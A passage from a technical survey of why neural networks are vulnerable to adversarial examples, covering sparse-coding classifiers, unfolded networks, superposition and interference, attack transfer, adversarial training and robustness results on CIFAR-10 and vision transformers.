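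Li and Li simulated the process with 20 training examples, two patches of 100 numbers and a signal of strength 10. Clean accuracy was 100% on the training set and 98.5% on new data, while robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on new data. But they also set the radius to 10, which lets the adversary erase the signal completely. Inputs from the two classes then look alike, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 50% on new data. The low robust accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show that training missed a robust solution, though the perfect robust accuracy on the training set still shows memorisation.

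The theorem also doesn't explain all of robust overfitting. It describes the network only at the end of training, when the gap is large, but Rice and colleagues found that robustness on new data first improves during training and then gets worse.

### Classifiers that compute a sparse code first

None of these explanations of the gap requires sparse coding data. The Gaussian and binary models are dense, the comparison of network sizes allows any well-separated classes, and patch data combine a single feature with dense noise. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, build sparsity into the classifier instead. It first computes a sparse code for the input:

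φ(x) = the z that minimises ½‖x − Mz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards a code that reconstructs the input accurately, and the second penalises the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which sets most entries to zero. A linear classifier then computes f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. Training learns both the dictionary M and the weights w. M has p columns, each with norm 1, and p may be larger than d.

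If the columns are orthonormal, each entry of the code is the dot product ⟨M_j, x⟩ moved towards zero by λ, or zero if its absolute value is below λ. A pair of ReLU neurons with threshold λ computes the same function, so the encoder generalises the gated network to dictionaries whose columns are not orthogonal.

The encoder gap measures how far the unused columns are from becoming active. For each column, compute

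λ − |⟨M_j, x − Mφ(x)⟩|

For each of the p dictionary columns, subtract the strength of its match with the unexplained part of the input from λ. The result is zero for active columns. The encoder gap g is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these p values, where s is a chosen limit on the number of active columns. If g is positive, at least p − s columns are unused, and their matches are each at least g below λ. Sparse coding data with little noise and nearly orthogonal columns produce such a gap, but other data can too. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with learned dictionaries.

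An ℓ2 perturbation of length τ changes the input by τ and its reconstruction Mφ(x) by at most another τ, so the unused columns stay unused if g is more than 2τ.

### A bound on the gap and a certificate

Theorem 4.1 limits the difference between the average attacked loss on the training set and on new data. Suppose that every example has an encoder gap above 2τ and that the loss lies between 0 and b. With high probability, the difference is at most

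b √( (d + 1) p log(3N / (2λ(1 − κ))) / N ) + smaller terms

The constant κ measures how much M can distort the length of a vector with at most s nonzero entries, and is zero when M's columns are orthonormal. The perturbation radius appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/N and in the minimum number of examples, which grows as g approaches 2τ. Since g can be measured only on the available examples, the proof sets half of them aside to estimate how often a new input has a smaller gap.

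The bound is much too loose for the data sets in use. MNIST has 784 pixels per image, and Sulam and colleagues used 256 columns with λ = 0.2. With these values, the first term alone stays above b, the largest possible loss, until there are about 3.4 million training images, and MNIST has only 60,000. In the numerical example with d = p = 10,000 and λ = 0.07, the first term falls below b at about 2.5 billion examples. The theorem shows that the number of examples needed is polynomial, but it doesn't explain good robustness on a small training set.

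Sulam and colleagues also give a certificate, a radius within which no perturbation can change a particular prediction. For two classes, the prediction is safe if

τ < min{ g/2, √(1 − κ) · |f(x)| / ‖w‖ }

The first limit keeps the unused columns out of the code, and the second keeps the output from changing sign. κ is hard to compute for a given dictionary, so in practice a bound based on the overlaps between columns replaces it.

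In the numerical example with orthonormal columns and k = 50, g/2 is 0.035 and ‖w‖ is 100. An input with margin 1 has an output of only 0.5 because the encoder halves the active entries. The certified radius is therefore 0.005, although the classifier withstands perturbations of about 0.07. Almost half of this difference is avoidable. The proof shows that at most s entries of the code can change, so only the weights of those entries need to be counted. With s = 50, the second limit would rise to 0.07 and the certified radius to 0.035.

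Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On 200 MNIST test images, Sulam and colleagues found that the sparse coding classifier's certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common prediction. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs a separate smoothed model for each noise level, and its guarantee had a 0.01% chance of failure in this experiment. The encoder's certificate is exact and quick to compute, but the certified radius can never exceed λ/2, which is 0.10 for one of the networks tested and 0.15 for the other. Raising λ allows larger radii but makes the code less detailed, which can reduce accuracy.

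### Unfolded networks

Computing the sparse code takes repeated steps, each applying a linear map and then a threshold. An unfolded network treats these steps as layers and learns their matrices from data. Sulam and colleagues trained their dictionary through 25 such steps. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) proves a bound on the robust generalisation gap for a network of this type.

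Her network reconstructs images instead of classifying them. It receives a small number of noisy measurements of an image and uses a learned matrix W that should turn the image into a sparse vector. The gap is therefore a difference in squared reconstruction error, and the adversary perturbs the measurements. If W has R rows, the network has L layers and there are N training examples, Kouni summarises the bound as

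gap ≤ order √( R L log(1 + τ) / N )

Earlier bounds for general networks multiply together one factor per layer, so they can grow exponentially with depth, whereas this one grows like √L. The proof covers one-step gradient attacks of bounded ℓ2 norm. It assumes bounds on the sizes of the inputs, outputs and gradients but doesn't require the images to be exactly sparse under W, so the result depends on the network's structure.

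The summary formula can't be right for small radii, since it gives a gap of zero when there is no attack. The full theorem effectively adds L and the logarithm of the radius τ rather than multiplying them, and other terms remain when τ is zero.

Kouni tested the scaling on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using a quarter as many measurements as pixels. The gap grew with both the radius and the number of layers, under both one-step attacks and ten-step PGD. For a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, it was 0.000018 at a radius of 0.01, 0.000041 at 0.1 and 0.000116 at 1. That is a 6-fold increase, compared with about 8-fold under the summary formula. On SVHN, the gap increased about 27-fold over the same range. It therefore grew with the radius on both data sets, as the theory predicts, but at roughly the predicted rate only on CIFAR-10.

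The experiments also show why a bound on the gap does not measure robustness. Adding rows to W increases the bound, but doing so lowered the reconstruction error on new images, with and without attacks. With ten times as many rows as pixels, the network's error on CIFAR-10 images attacked at radius 1 was 0.034, compared with 0.229 for another unfolded network with an orthogonal matrix. The two networks also unfold different algorithms, so the number of rows may not explain all of the difference.

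## What happens when a network stores more features than it has dimensions

In the proofs about sparse coding data, the features are at right angles and the network has more neurons than features. Real networks may have fewer neurons than features. A layer with 500 neurons has at most 500 directions at right angles, so if it represents 5,000 features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When directions overlap, activating one feature changes the values the network computes for the others, an effect called interference. An adversary could exploit interference even if training left no dense mixtures behind.

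### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to copy a list of features through a narrow layer. In the notation of the sparse coding model, the network receives the hidden vector z itself and learns its own dictionary M, which has more columns than rows:

h = Mz

z′ = ReLU(Mᵀh + b)

Here h is the narrow layer, b is a bias and z′ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between z and z′, weighted by feature importance. The reading of feature i is the dot product ⟨M_i, h⟩, so MᵀM, the matrix of dot products between the columns of M, shows how strongly each feature affects each reading. Without superposition, MᵀM has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

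With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When every feature was active in every input, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When 80% of feature values were zero, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

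The ReLU makes superposition useful here. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference, and a negative bias removes small positive interference. When the data are sparse, interfering features are rarely active together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, with two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

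Networks may not be able to use superposition when the features are not sparse. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) narrowed the layers of small networks that reverse or sort sequences. The networks reached about one feature per dimension and then began to fail instead of going into superposition. Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input.

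### How small changes add up

Suppose the five directions form a regular pentagon and have length 1. The row of MᵀM for feature 1 is then

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

If feature 2 alone is active at full strength, the reading of feature 1 is 0.31, and a bias of −0.31 brings it back to zero. If feature 3 alone is active, the reading is −0.81 and the ReLU sets it to zero.

Suppose an adversary wants to raise the reading of feature 1 by 0.1. Without superposition, this requires raising feature 1 by 0.1. In the pentagon, the adversary can instead raise feature 1 by 0.04, raise features 2 and 5 by 0.012 each, and lower features 3 and 4 by 0.032 each. Slightly more than half of the effect comes from features 3 and 4. The perturbation has length 0.063 instead of 0.1, because the row has length 1.58 instead of 1.

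If the feature directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, the length of each row is the square root of the number of features per dimension, or about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. The squared error that an attack can cause in one reading therefore grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension, as long as the ReLU lets the change through.

The bias offers less protection than the gates in Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier. The threshold of those gates lies between zero and the smallest size of an active feature. Here active features can be arbitrarily small, and interference alone can bring a reading up to the threshold. This happens to feature 1 when feature 2 is fully active, so any further increase in feature 1's reading raises its output.

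Elhage and colleagues measured adversarial vulnerability using ℓ2 perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input norm. Attacks based on gradient descent worked poorly on very sparse data, because most ReLUs output zero and provide no gradient. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of MᵀM and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

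These networks reconstruct features and have no classes, so an attack succeeds to the extent that it increases the reconstruction error. More training data would not remove the weakness, because Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can minimise the clean loss even with unlimited sparse data. The architecture causes the weakness, since a network this narrow cannot store all the features at right angles.

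"Toy Models of Superposition" also tests adversarial training, with attacks on one randomly chosen feature at a time. The training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations as large as 80% of the input's norm. The paper stops short of concluding that superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without it.

### The argmax task

Stevinson and colleagues studied classification with the synthetic task mentioned earlier, in which the true label is the class with the most evidence. The evidence is sparse, with each piece either zero or between 0 and 1. A linear network maps the evidence z to a hidden layer h = Mz and gives each class c the score ⟨w_c, h⟩. This layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the class directions must overlap. The trained networks still classified more than 95% of clean inputs correctly.

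Their Proposition 1 gives the best perturbation for raising the score of class b relative to class a. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the two scores by

⟨w_b − w_a, Mδ⟩ = ⟨Mᵀ(w_b − w_a), δ⟩

For a fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ points along Mᵀ(w_b − w_a). The adversary therefore changes each piece of evidence in proportion to the dot product of that evidence's direction with w_b − w_a. In the trained networks, evidence for a class points in nearly the same direction as that class's w_c. The best perturbation would change only the evidence for classes a and b if all class directions were at right angles, but when directions overlap, it can also change the evidence for other classes.

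The pentagon shows how this produces an error. Suppose there are five classes with one piece of evidence each, and the input is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.2). The true label is class 1, and the network scores it 0.36 above class 2. The adversary changes the input to (0.72, 0.68, 0.13, 0, 0.07). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now scores it 0.04 below class 2. Almost three quarters of this change in the margin comes from the changes to classes 3 and 5. A network with five dimensions and orthogonal class directions would still classify the changed input as class 1.

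Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula against the perturbations that PGD found at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output gave the same values for the two larger networks.

These similarities are weak evidence that superposition causes the errors. The formula is the gradient of a difference between two scores, and it holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. PGD follows a closely related gradient, so its perturbations should point in nearly the same direction whatever makes the network vulnerable. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

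In a more informative experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged, so the perturbations used only the classes whose directions interfered with each other.

They also show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine the attack. Suppose a network stores three classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 2 at right angles. If class 3 points halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If we turn class 3 by 90 degrees, so that it lies between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, the same attack strongly changes that evidence.

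### Why some attacks transfer

If two networks arrange their features in the same way, apart from a rotation of the narrow layer, their dot products are identical and so are their best attacks. If the arrangements differ, an attack designed for one network can be useless against the other. In the example above, the adversary's perturbation works when the classes go round the pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If another network arranges them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, the same perturbation hardly changes the difference between the scores of classes 1 and 2, because the changes to classes 3 and 5 now cancel the changes to classes 1 and 2.

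Stevinson and colleagues used correlations in the training data to control how features were arranged. Features that are often active together interfere often, so training tends to place them where they interfere less. For each of three kinds of data, the researchers compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. The transfer rates below are for seven classes in two dimensions, and the similarity between arrangements is for six classes, also in two dimensions.

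| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Each class is active together with one partner | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle are often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Pairing places the two partners at right angles but leaves the rest of the arrangement free, whereas the cycle fixes the order of all the classes. This experiment supports the account better than the cosine similarities do, because changing the arrangement had a large effect on the attacks. The account explains transfer between networks of the same width trained on the same kind of data, which is an easier case than transfer between different architectures.

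### Removing the compression

Stevinson and colleagues also gave the narrow layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then learned orthogonal class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any radius they tested. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the recomputed true label.

A second experiment kept the width fixed and increased the number of classes. The figures are robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2.

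| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also mean more wrong answers to choose from, which could reduce accuracy even without interference. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the network was right on 87.2% of attacked inputs with 10 classes in five dimensions and on 31.0% with only 6 classes in two dimensions.

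In the first column of figures, robust accuracy is below 100% even with one class per dimension, which seems to conflict with the 1,000 failed attacks. This may be because the figures also count attacks that change the true label and inputs the network gets wrong before any attack. Stevinson and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The experiments show that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples in this task. A layer with fewer dimensions than classes cannot give every class an orthogonal direction, so removing superposition requires widening the layer or reducing the number of classes. The experiments therefore cannot compare overlapping and orthogonal directions at the same width and number of classes.

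### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, returned to the reconstruction task with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked them with one gradient step, after adding a little noise so that fewer ReLUs were stuck at zero. The attack radius was again a tenth of the average input length. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped at the sparsity where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

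Gorton and Lewis did not expect this drop. The number of features per dimension does not predict it on its own, so the arrangement of the features must matter too. Gorton and Lewis report a correlation of 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability for the attacks that Elhage and colleagues used, not for this gradient attack.

They changed superposition only indirectly, by changing the sparsity of the data, so the attacked inputs differed as well. They argue that this difference in inputs should work against their finding, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and leave an adversary fewer ways to affect the output. They also tested adversarial training, which changes the network without changing the data, by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were more robust and had less superposition by the researchers' measure.

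Their measure adds up the squared lengths of all the columns of M and divides by the width. (The printed formula divides by the number of features instead, but the values in their graphs fit dividing by the width.) The measure falls if the network drops features, but also if it keeps all of them and shortens their columns. It therefore cannot show whether adversarial training makes the network store fewer features.

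Comparing interference directly has the same problem, because dot products depend on the lengths of the columns as well as the angles between them. Gorton and Lewis report that the average interference between different features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one, based on a graph comparing one network of each kind. Shortening every column by 30% would also roughly halve the dot products without changing any angles. Gorton and Lewis found strikingly similar arrangements in ordinary and robust networks, which is consistent with a difference in length alone. Comparing the cosines between columns would show whether the angles differ, regardless of the columns' lengths.

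Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy results show that it can be a cause, but not how much it contributes in networks trained for other tasks. Adversarial training also has a less uniform effect on images than in the toy models. Bereska and colleagues found that it raised their estimate of the number of features in some networks and lowered it in others.

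### An experiment with labelled features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which reduces superposition because there are fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same toy model and counted a feature as dropped if its column in the weight matrix was shorter than 0.01. In a first experiment, where all 100 features had the same distribution, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary networks at all four sparsity levels, from 78% to 90% zeros. Elimadi chose this range because the difference appears there.

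The main experiment used 30 "robust" features, which were multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" features, which were multiplied by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while ordinary networks dropped no features at the two highest sparsity levels.

The match is perfect, but the experiment's design may guarantee it. Elimadi sets the attack radius to a tenth of the average input length, and the 30 strong features account for nearly all of that length. If the rule also applied in this experiment, the radius was between about 0.9 and 1.4, which is five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take (0.2). The radius was also nearly twice the typical length of all the weak features together, so an adversary could erase every weak feature in an input without using the whole radius.

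The network also would have gained little by keeping the weak features, since ignoring all 70 adds a squared error of only about 0.25 to 0.5 on a typical clean input. The squared length of the perturbation is larger, about 0.9 to 1.8, and storing more features in the same 20 dimensions would amplify the perturbation. The strong features are always larger than 4.6 when active, so the adversary cannot erase them.

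The result therefore shows that adversarial training drops features that are tiny compared with the attack. It is weaker evidence about non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, which predict a class until an adversary reverses them, because this experiment has no classes. Using features with a range of intermediate sizes, or a smaller attack radius, would test this better.

The first experiment also weakens Elimadi's explanation that the extra features are dropped because there are distinct kinds of feature. All the features in that experiment were of one kind, so adversarial training can apparently reduce the number of stored features even when they don't differ, perhaps because storing more features amplifies the attack.

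He adds that the dropped features had worse interference than the kept ones, but the measurement has several problems:

- The printed formula compares the wrong things. In the notation used here, it is MMᵀ, a table of 20 by 20 numbers that compares the dimensions of the narrow layer. Comparing the 100 features requires MᵀM. The text refers to the columns of M, so the code may be correct even though the formula is not.
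- Elimadi scales the columns to the same length before comparing them. A dropped feature has a column shorter than 0.01, so this step magnifies a direction that hardly affects the network.
- He takes a total interference near −1 as a sign that a feature has a partner pointing the opposite way. But in the pentagon, where no two features are opposite, the total for each feature is also exactly −1. Any set of directions of length 1 that add up to zero gives the same value.

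### Interference compared with dense mixtures

With both dense mixtures and interference, one reading responds weakly to many other features, so the adversary can change all of them to make the effects add up. But Allen-Zhu and Li's network is fragile even though it has enough dimensions for its features. Shi and colleagues point out that a single neuron can respond to several features even when the feature directions are all at right angles, so such a neuron is not proof of superposition.

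| | Dense mixtures | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | At right angles | Overlapping |
| Origin | Clean training adds a little of every feature to each neuron | The layer has fewer dimensions than features |
| Clean loss | A robust network can fit equally well | Superposition can give the lowest loss |
| A wider layer | Does not prevent them | Can remove the overlap |
| Adversarial training | Removes the mixtures and keeps the features | Has to drop or weaken features, or rearrange them |

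The weak responses also add up differently. In the numerical example with 10,000 features, a neuron's dense mixture is only half as long as its main feature, but one perturbation affects the mixtures in all the open neurons at once. In the pentagon, the interfering part of a single row has length 1.22, compared with 1 for the feature itself. But each feature has a different row, so the adversary needs a different perturbation for each target.

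The two causes also differ in whether robustness has to reduce performance. Removing dense mixtures need not reduce clean accuracy, at least in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory. But when a layer has too few dimensions for its features, Elhage and colleagues predict that a robust network will perform worse, because it has to represent fewer features.

The absence of successful attacks at full width does not rule out dense mixtures, because the argmax task defines the true label differently. It recomputes the label from all the evidence, however small, so a full-width network that adds up the evidence correctly must agree with the new label. Under the same rule, the linear classifier on noiseless sparse coding data would have no adversarial examples either, because it computes the vote exactly.

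Allen-Zhu and Li keep the original label because their generator never produces real features with such small coefficients. This rule matters for the earlier attack on dense mixtures, which shifts each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.0005. If those shifts counted toward the label, they would move the total by 5, more than the typical margin of 1. The attack would then have changed the true label, and the network's new answer would be correct.

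Dense mixtures are therefore enough to make a wide two-layer network fragile when it is trained on sparse coding data, within the range of sparsity that the proofs cover. Interference is enough in the narrow networks of the reconstruction and argmax tasks. Neither is necessary for adversarial examples in general. Allen-Zhu and Li's network is vulnerable without interference, the pentagon is vulnerable without dense mixtures, and the averaged neurons that Li and colleagues found on clustered data are vulnerable without either. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and expect it to matter most where a network is short of dimensions. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether interference is necessary in deep networks generally, and how often it is a cause.

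## How well the account fits natural images

Nobody knows the dictionary behind photographs, so researchers can't search an image network for dense mixtures directly, but they can test what should follow if the mixtures exist. Adversarial training should change each neuron only a little. A few of a robust network's features should be enough to rebuild a photograph, while rebuilding an attack on a clean-trained network should take many. After purification, robust accuracy should be close to clean accuracy. If interference also contributes, the overlaps between feature directions should predict an attack's side effects. And a classifier that ignores weak features should be harder to fool.

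### How much neurons change

Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, before training, after clean training on CIFAR-10, and after further adversarial training. They measured similarity by the absolute cosine of the angle between weight vectors. For most neurons, they expected a similarity of at most about 0.2 between the random starting weights and the trained weights, and at least about 0.8 between the clean-trained and adversarially trained weights. They also expected a similarity of at most about 0.2 between different neurons. They report that both networks followed this pattern. In ResNet-34, the clean-trained weights gave a clean accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while the nearby adversarially trained weights gave a clean accuracy above 65% and a robust accuracy above 42%.

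The low cosines with the starting weights show that these networks learn features during training, unlike a tangent kernel, whose features stay fixed. The cosines between the two stages are far above chance. A first-layer neuron in AlexNet has 363 weights, and two random vectors of that dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.05.

But a cosine of 0.8 can reflect a large change. If adversarial training removes a part of the neuron that is orthogonal to the rest, then at that cosine the part made up 36% of the neuron's squared length. In the numerical example with d = 10,000 and k = 50, removing the whole dense mixture would give a cosine of 0.89. The measurements are therefore compatible with purification, but we can't tell from them what the training removed.

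The training schedule also favoured small changes. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial phase once the network matched the accuracy of an earlier adversarially trained network, because neurons can drift much further in longer training and even swap places. The main finding still holds, since a small change was enough to restore robustness. However, weights often stay close to a trained starting point whatever kind of training follows, so the cosine after an equally long phase of further clean training would be a useful comparison.

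### Retraining the later layers

The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested the layers of ResNet-34 separately. They trained the network adversarially for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), froze every layer before a chosen one, and gave that layer and all later ones new random weights. They then trained the new weights for 50 epochs on clean images, followed by up to 50 epochs of adversarial training. They did this for nine choices of layer, from the 9th to the 29th of 31 convolutional layers.

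After the clean phase, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. When clean training started from the 29th layer, it changed only the last three convolutional layers and the output layer. By contrast, when Xing and colleagues retrained only the output layer of a robust ResNet-18 on clean images, the network kept most of its robustness. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, but together they suggest that clean training destroys robustness when it can form new hidden neurons and mostly preserves it when it can only reweight robust ones.

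Dense mixtures would explain the robust accuracy of 0%, because they form in hidden neurons. But the result is equally consistent with the new layers having learned averaged neurons, or having combined any non-robust features that still passed through the frozen layers.

Allen-Zhu and Li also made pictures of what individual neurons respond to, starting from a random image and following the gradient for 2,000 steps to increase one neuron's output. In deep layers, clean-trained neurons mostly produced noise, while adversarially trained neurons produced recognisable shapes. Allen-Zhu and Li describe one change as going from "car + mixtures" to "pure car". Stronger attacks during training made the effect stronger. The pictures look as the theory predicts, but the gradient passes through all the earlier layers, so a picture doesn't show the weights of one neuron alone.

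### Sparse photographs and dense attacks

Allen-Zhu and Li used Lasso to test whether photographs are sparse, with a layer's learned filters as the dictionary. Lasso finds a sparse code in much the same way as the encoder of Sulam and colleagues. With filters from the first layer of an adversarially trained AlexNet, Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt example images using on average 4.05% or less of the available coefficients.

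Allen-Zhu and Li then compared clean-trained and robust filters on 100 images, using AlexNet, ResNet-16 and ResNet-34. Both kinds of filter gave sparse reconstructions, but those from the robust filters were sparser. The images were the first 100 that the robust classifier labelled correctly. This choice could have biased the result, though they say the plots look similar for the first 100 training images.

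It is less clear whether photographs are as sparse as the proofs require. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If there are about as many coefficients and 4.05% of them are active, the image has about 124 active features. The theorems allow at most d^0.499, or about 55, and the proof that adversarial training beats clean training covers only about 15 to 25. The comparison is rough, because these limits ignore constants and Lasso can always use fewer coefficients if we accept a worse reconstruction. Counting active coefficients also doesn't test two other assumptions, that features are independent and that there is a gap between zero and the smallest active coefficient.

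The theory also predicts that attacks on a clean-trained network use many features at once. Allen-Zhu and Li rescaled perturbations to have a similar mean and spread to real images, then rebuilt them from robust filters. Perturbations against clean-trained networks needed more filters than those against robust networks. Robust filters could still express the clean-trained networks' perturbations, since with enough filters the remaining error was below 0.00005 for AlexNet.

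However, using robust filters to rebuild both kinds of perturbation favours the robust network. In AlexNet, the gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the network's own first-layer filters, with zero weight for inactive neurons. An ℓ2 attack that follows this gradient on the robust network therefore starts out as a sum of some of the robust filters. An attack on the clean-trained network is a sum of different filters, so rebuilding it from robust ones is likely to take more of them. A fairer test would rebuild each perturbation from the filters of the network it attacks.

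### The gap between clean and robust accuracy

In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, adversarial training brings both clean and robust error close to zero. Their ResNet-34 fell far short of this on CIFAR-10 in 2020, as the table below shows for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

Networks have improved a lot since then, partly because they are larger and train on more data. According to an older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, reproduced in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models, the top two networks each trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16, a very deep and wide relative of ResNet-34, in first place on CIFAR-10. The last row of the table gives the most robust network in Bunzel's review.

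| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, clean training, 2020 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 93.9 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial training, 2020 | 71.6% | 45.7% | 25.9 |
| Leader on the older copy of RobustBench | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.2 |
| Most robust network in Bunzel's review | 93.6% | 75.28% | 18.3 |

The table understates the progress, because the first two rows use seven-step PGD and the others use AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The network in the last row has almost the same clean accuracy as the clean-trained ResNet-34. This fits the theory's claim that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy much, although a clean-trained network of the same size would have higher clean accuracy.

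The theory covers only small perturbations, so the remaining gap doesn't refute it. The brightness values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical image has an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from the average image. A perturbation that shifts every brightness value by 8/255 has a length of 1.7, about an eighth of that distance. In the numerical example, where the signal has length 1, the same proportion gives a radius of 0.125. Perturbations can open gates once their length reaches 0.07, so one of length 0.125 can do so, and it can flip more than 60% of inputs even if it opens none. Since the best network resists the attack on about three quarters of images, CIFAR-10 classes must be easier to separate than the classes in the example.

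For the gated classifier, halving a small radius should roughly halve the share of inputs that an attack can flip. In ResNet-34, the attack flipped 36% of correctly classified images at 8/255 and 25% at 4/255. Allen-Zhu and Li's two ℓ2 attacks flipped 34% at radius 1 and 24% at radius 0.5. In both norms, halving the radius reduced the share by about 30%, less than the reduction expected for the gated classifier.

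A shortage of data may explain some of the difference. Large networks can resist nearly every attack on their training images, so purification could be working on those images even though the networks still fail on many new ones.

### Interference in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues tested the interference account on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer h before the output and varied its width between 0.2 and 1 dimension per class. As in their argmax task, the score for class c is ⟨w_c, h⟩.

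For an attack that changes the classification from s to t, the interference formula predicts that the score of any other class c changes in proportion to ⟨w_c, w_t − w_s⟩. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with gradient-based estimates of the attack's effect on each score. They left out s and t because including them would automatically raise the correlation. One attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows the average correlations at an attack radius of 2/255.

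| Data set | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The correlations fall as the layer widens, as predicted, but some of this pattern would appear whatever made the network vulnerable. An attack moves h by Δh and changes each score by about ⟨w_c, Δh⟩. To succeed, it has to raise the score of t relative to s, so Δh must point at least partly along w_t − w_s. In a two-dimensional layer, h can move in only one other direction, so a high correlation is hard to avoid, while a ten-dimensional layer has nine other directions. When the class directions are nearly at right angles, the predicted changes are also close to zero, so the correlation mostly compares small irregularities.

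The narrower transformers were also less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the one with two dimensions for ten classes classified 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy was higher and depended less on the layer's width. The overlap between class directions again shrank as the layer widened, so the lower accuracy of the narrow transformers doesn't explain that trend.

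In the argmax task, attacks stopped working once there were as many dimensions as classes, but the transformers could still be fooled at that width, as shown by the last column, whose correlations come from successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine between class directions had by then fallen from 0.61 to 0.12. Most of the remaining vulnerability must therefore have another source, possibly interference in earlier layers.

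Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without the narrow layer and increased the weight decay instead. They estimated a layer's effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of its variance. As weight decay increased, this dimension fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may make networks vulnerable. Testing this would require measuring robust accuracy at each level of weight decay, because the correlation measures which scores an attack changes rather than how often attacks succeed.

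Class directions were also similar in networks trained from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the networks' patterns of overlap had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions. If interference shapes attacks on photographs, this would help explain why attacks transfer between networks.

### Hidden features in robust networks

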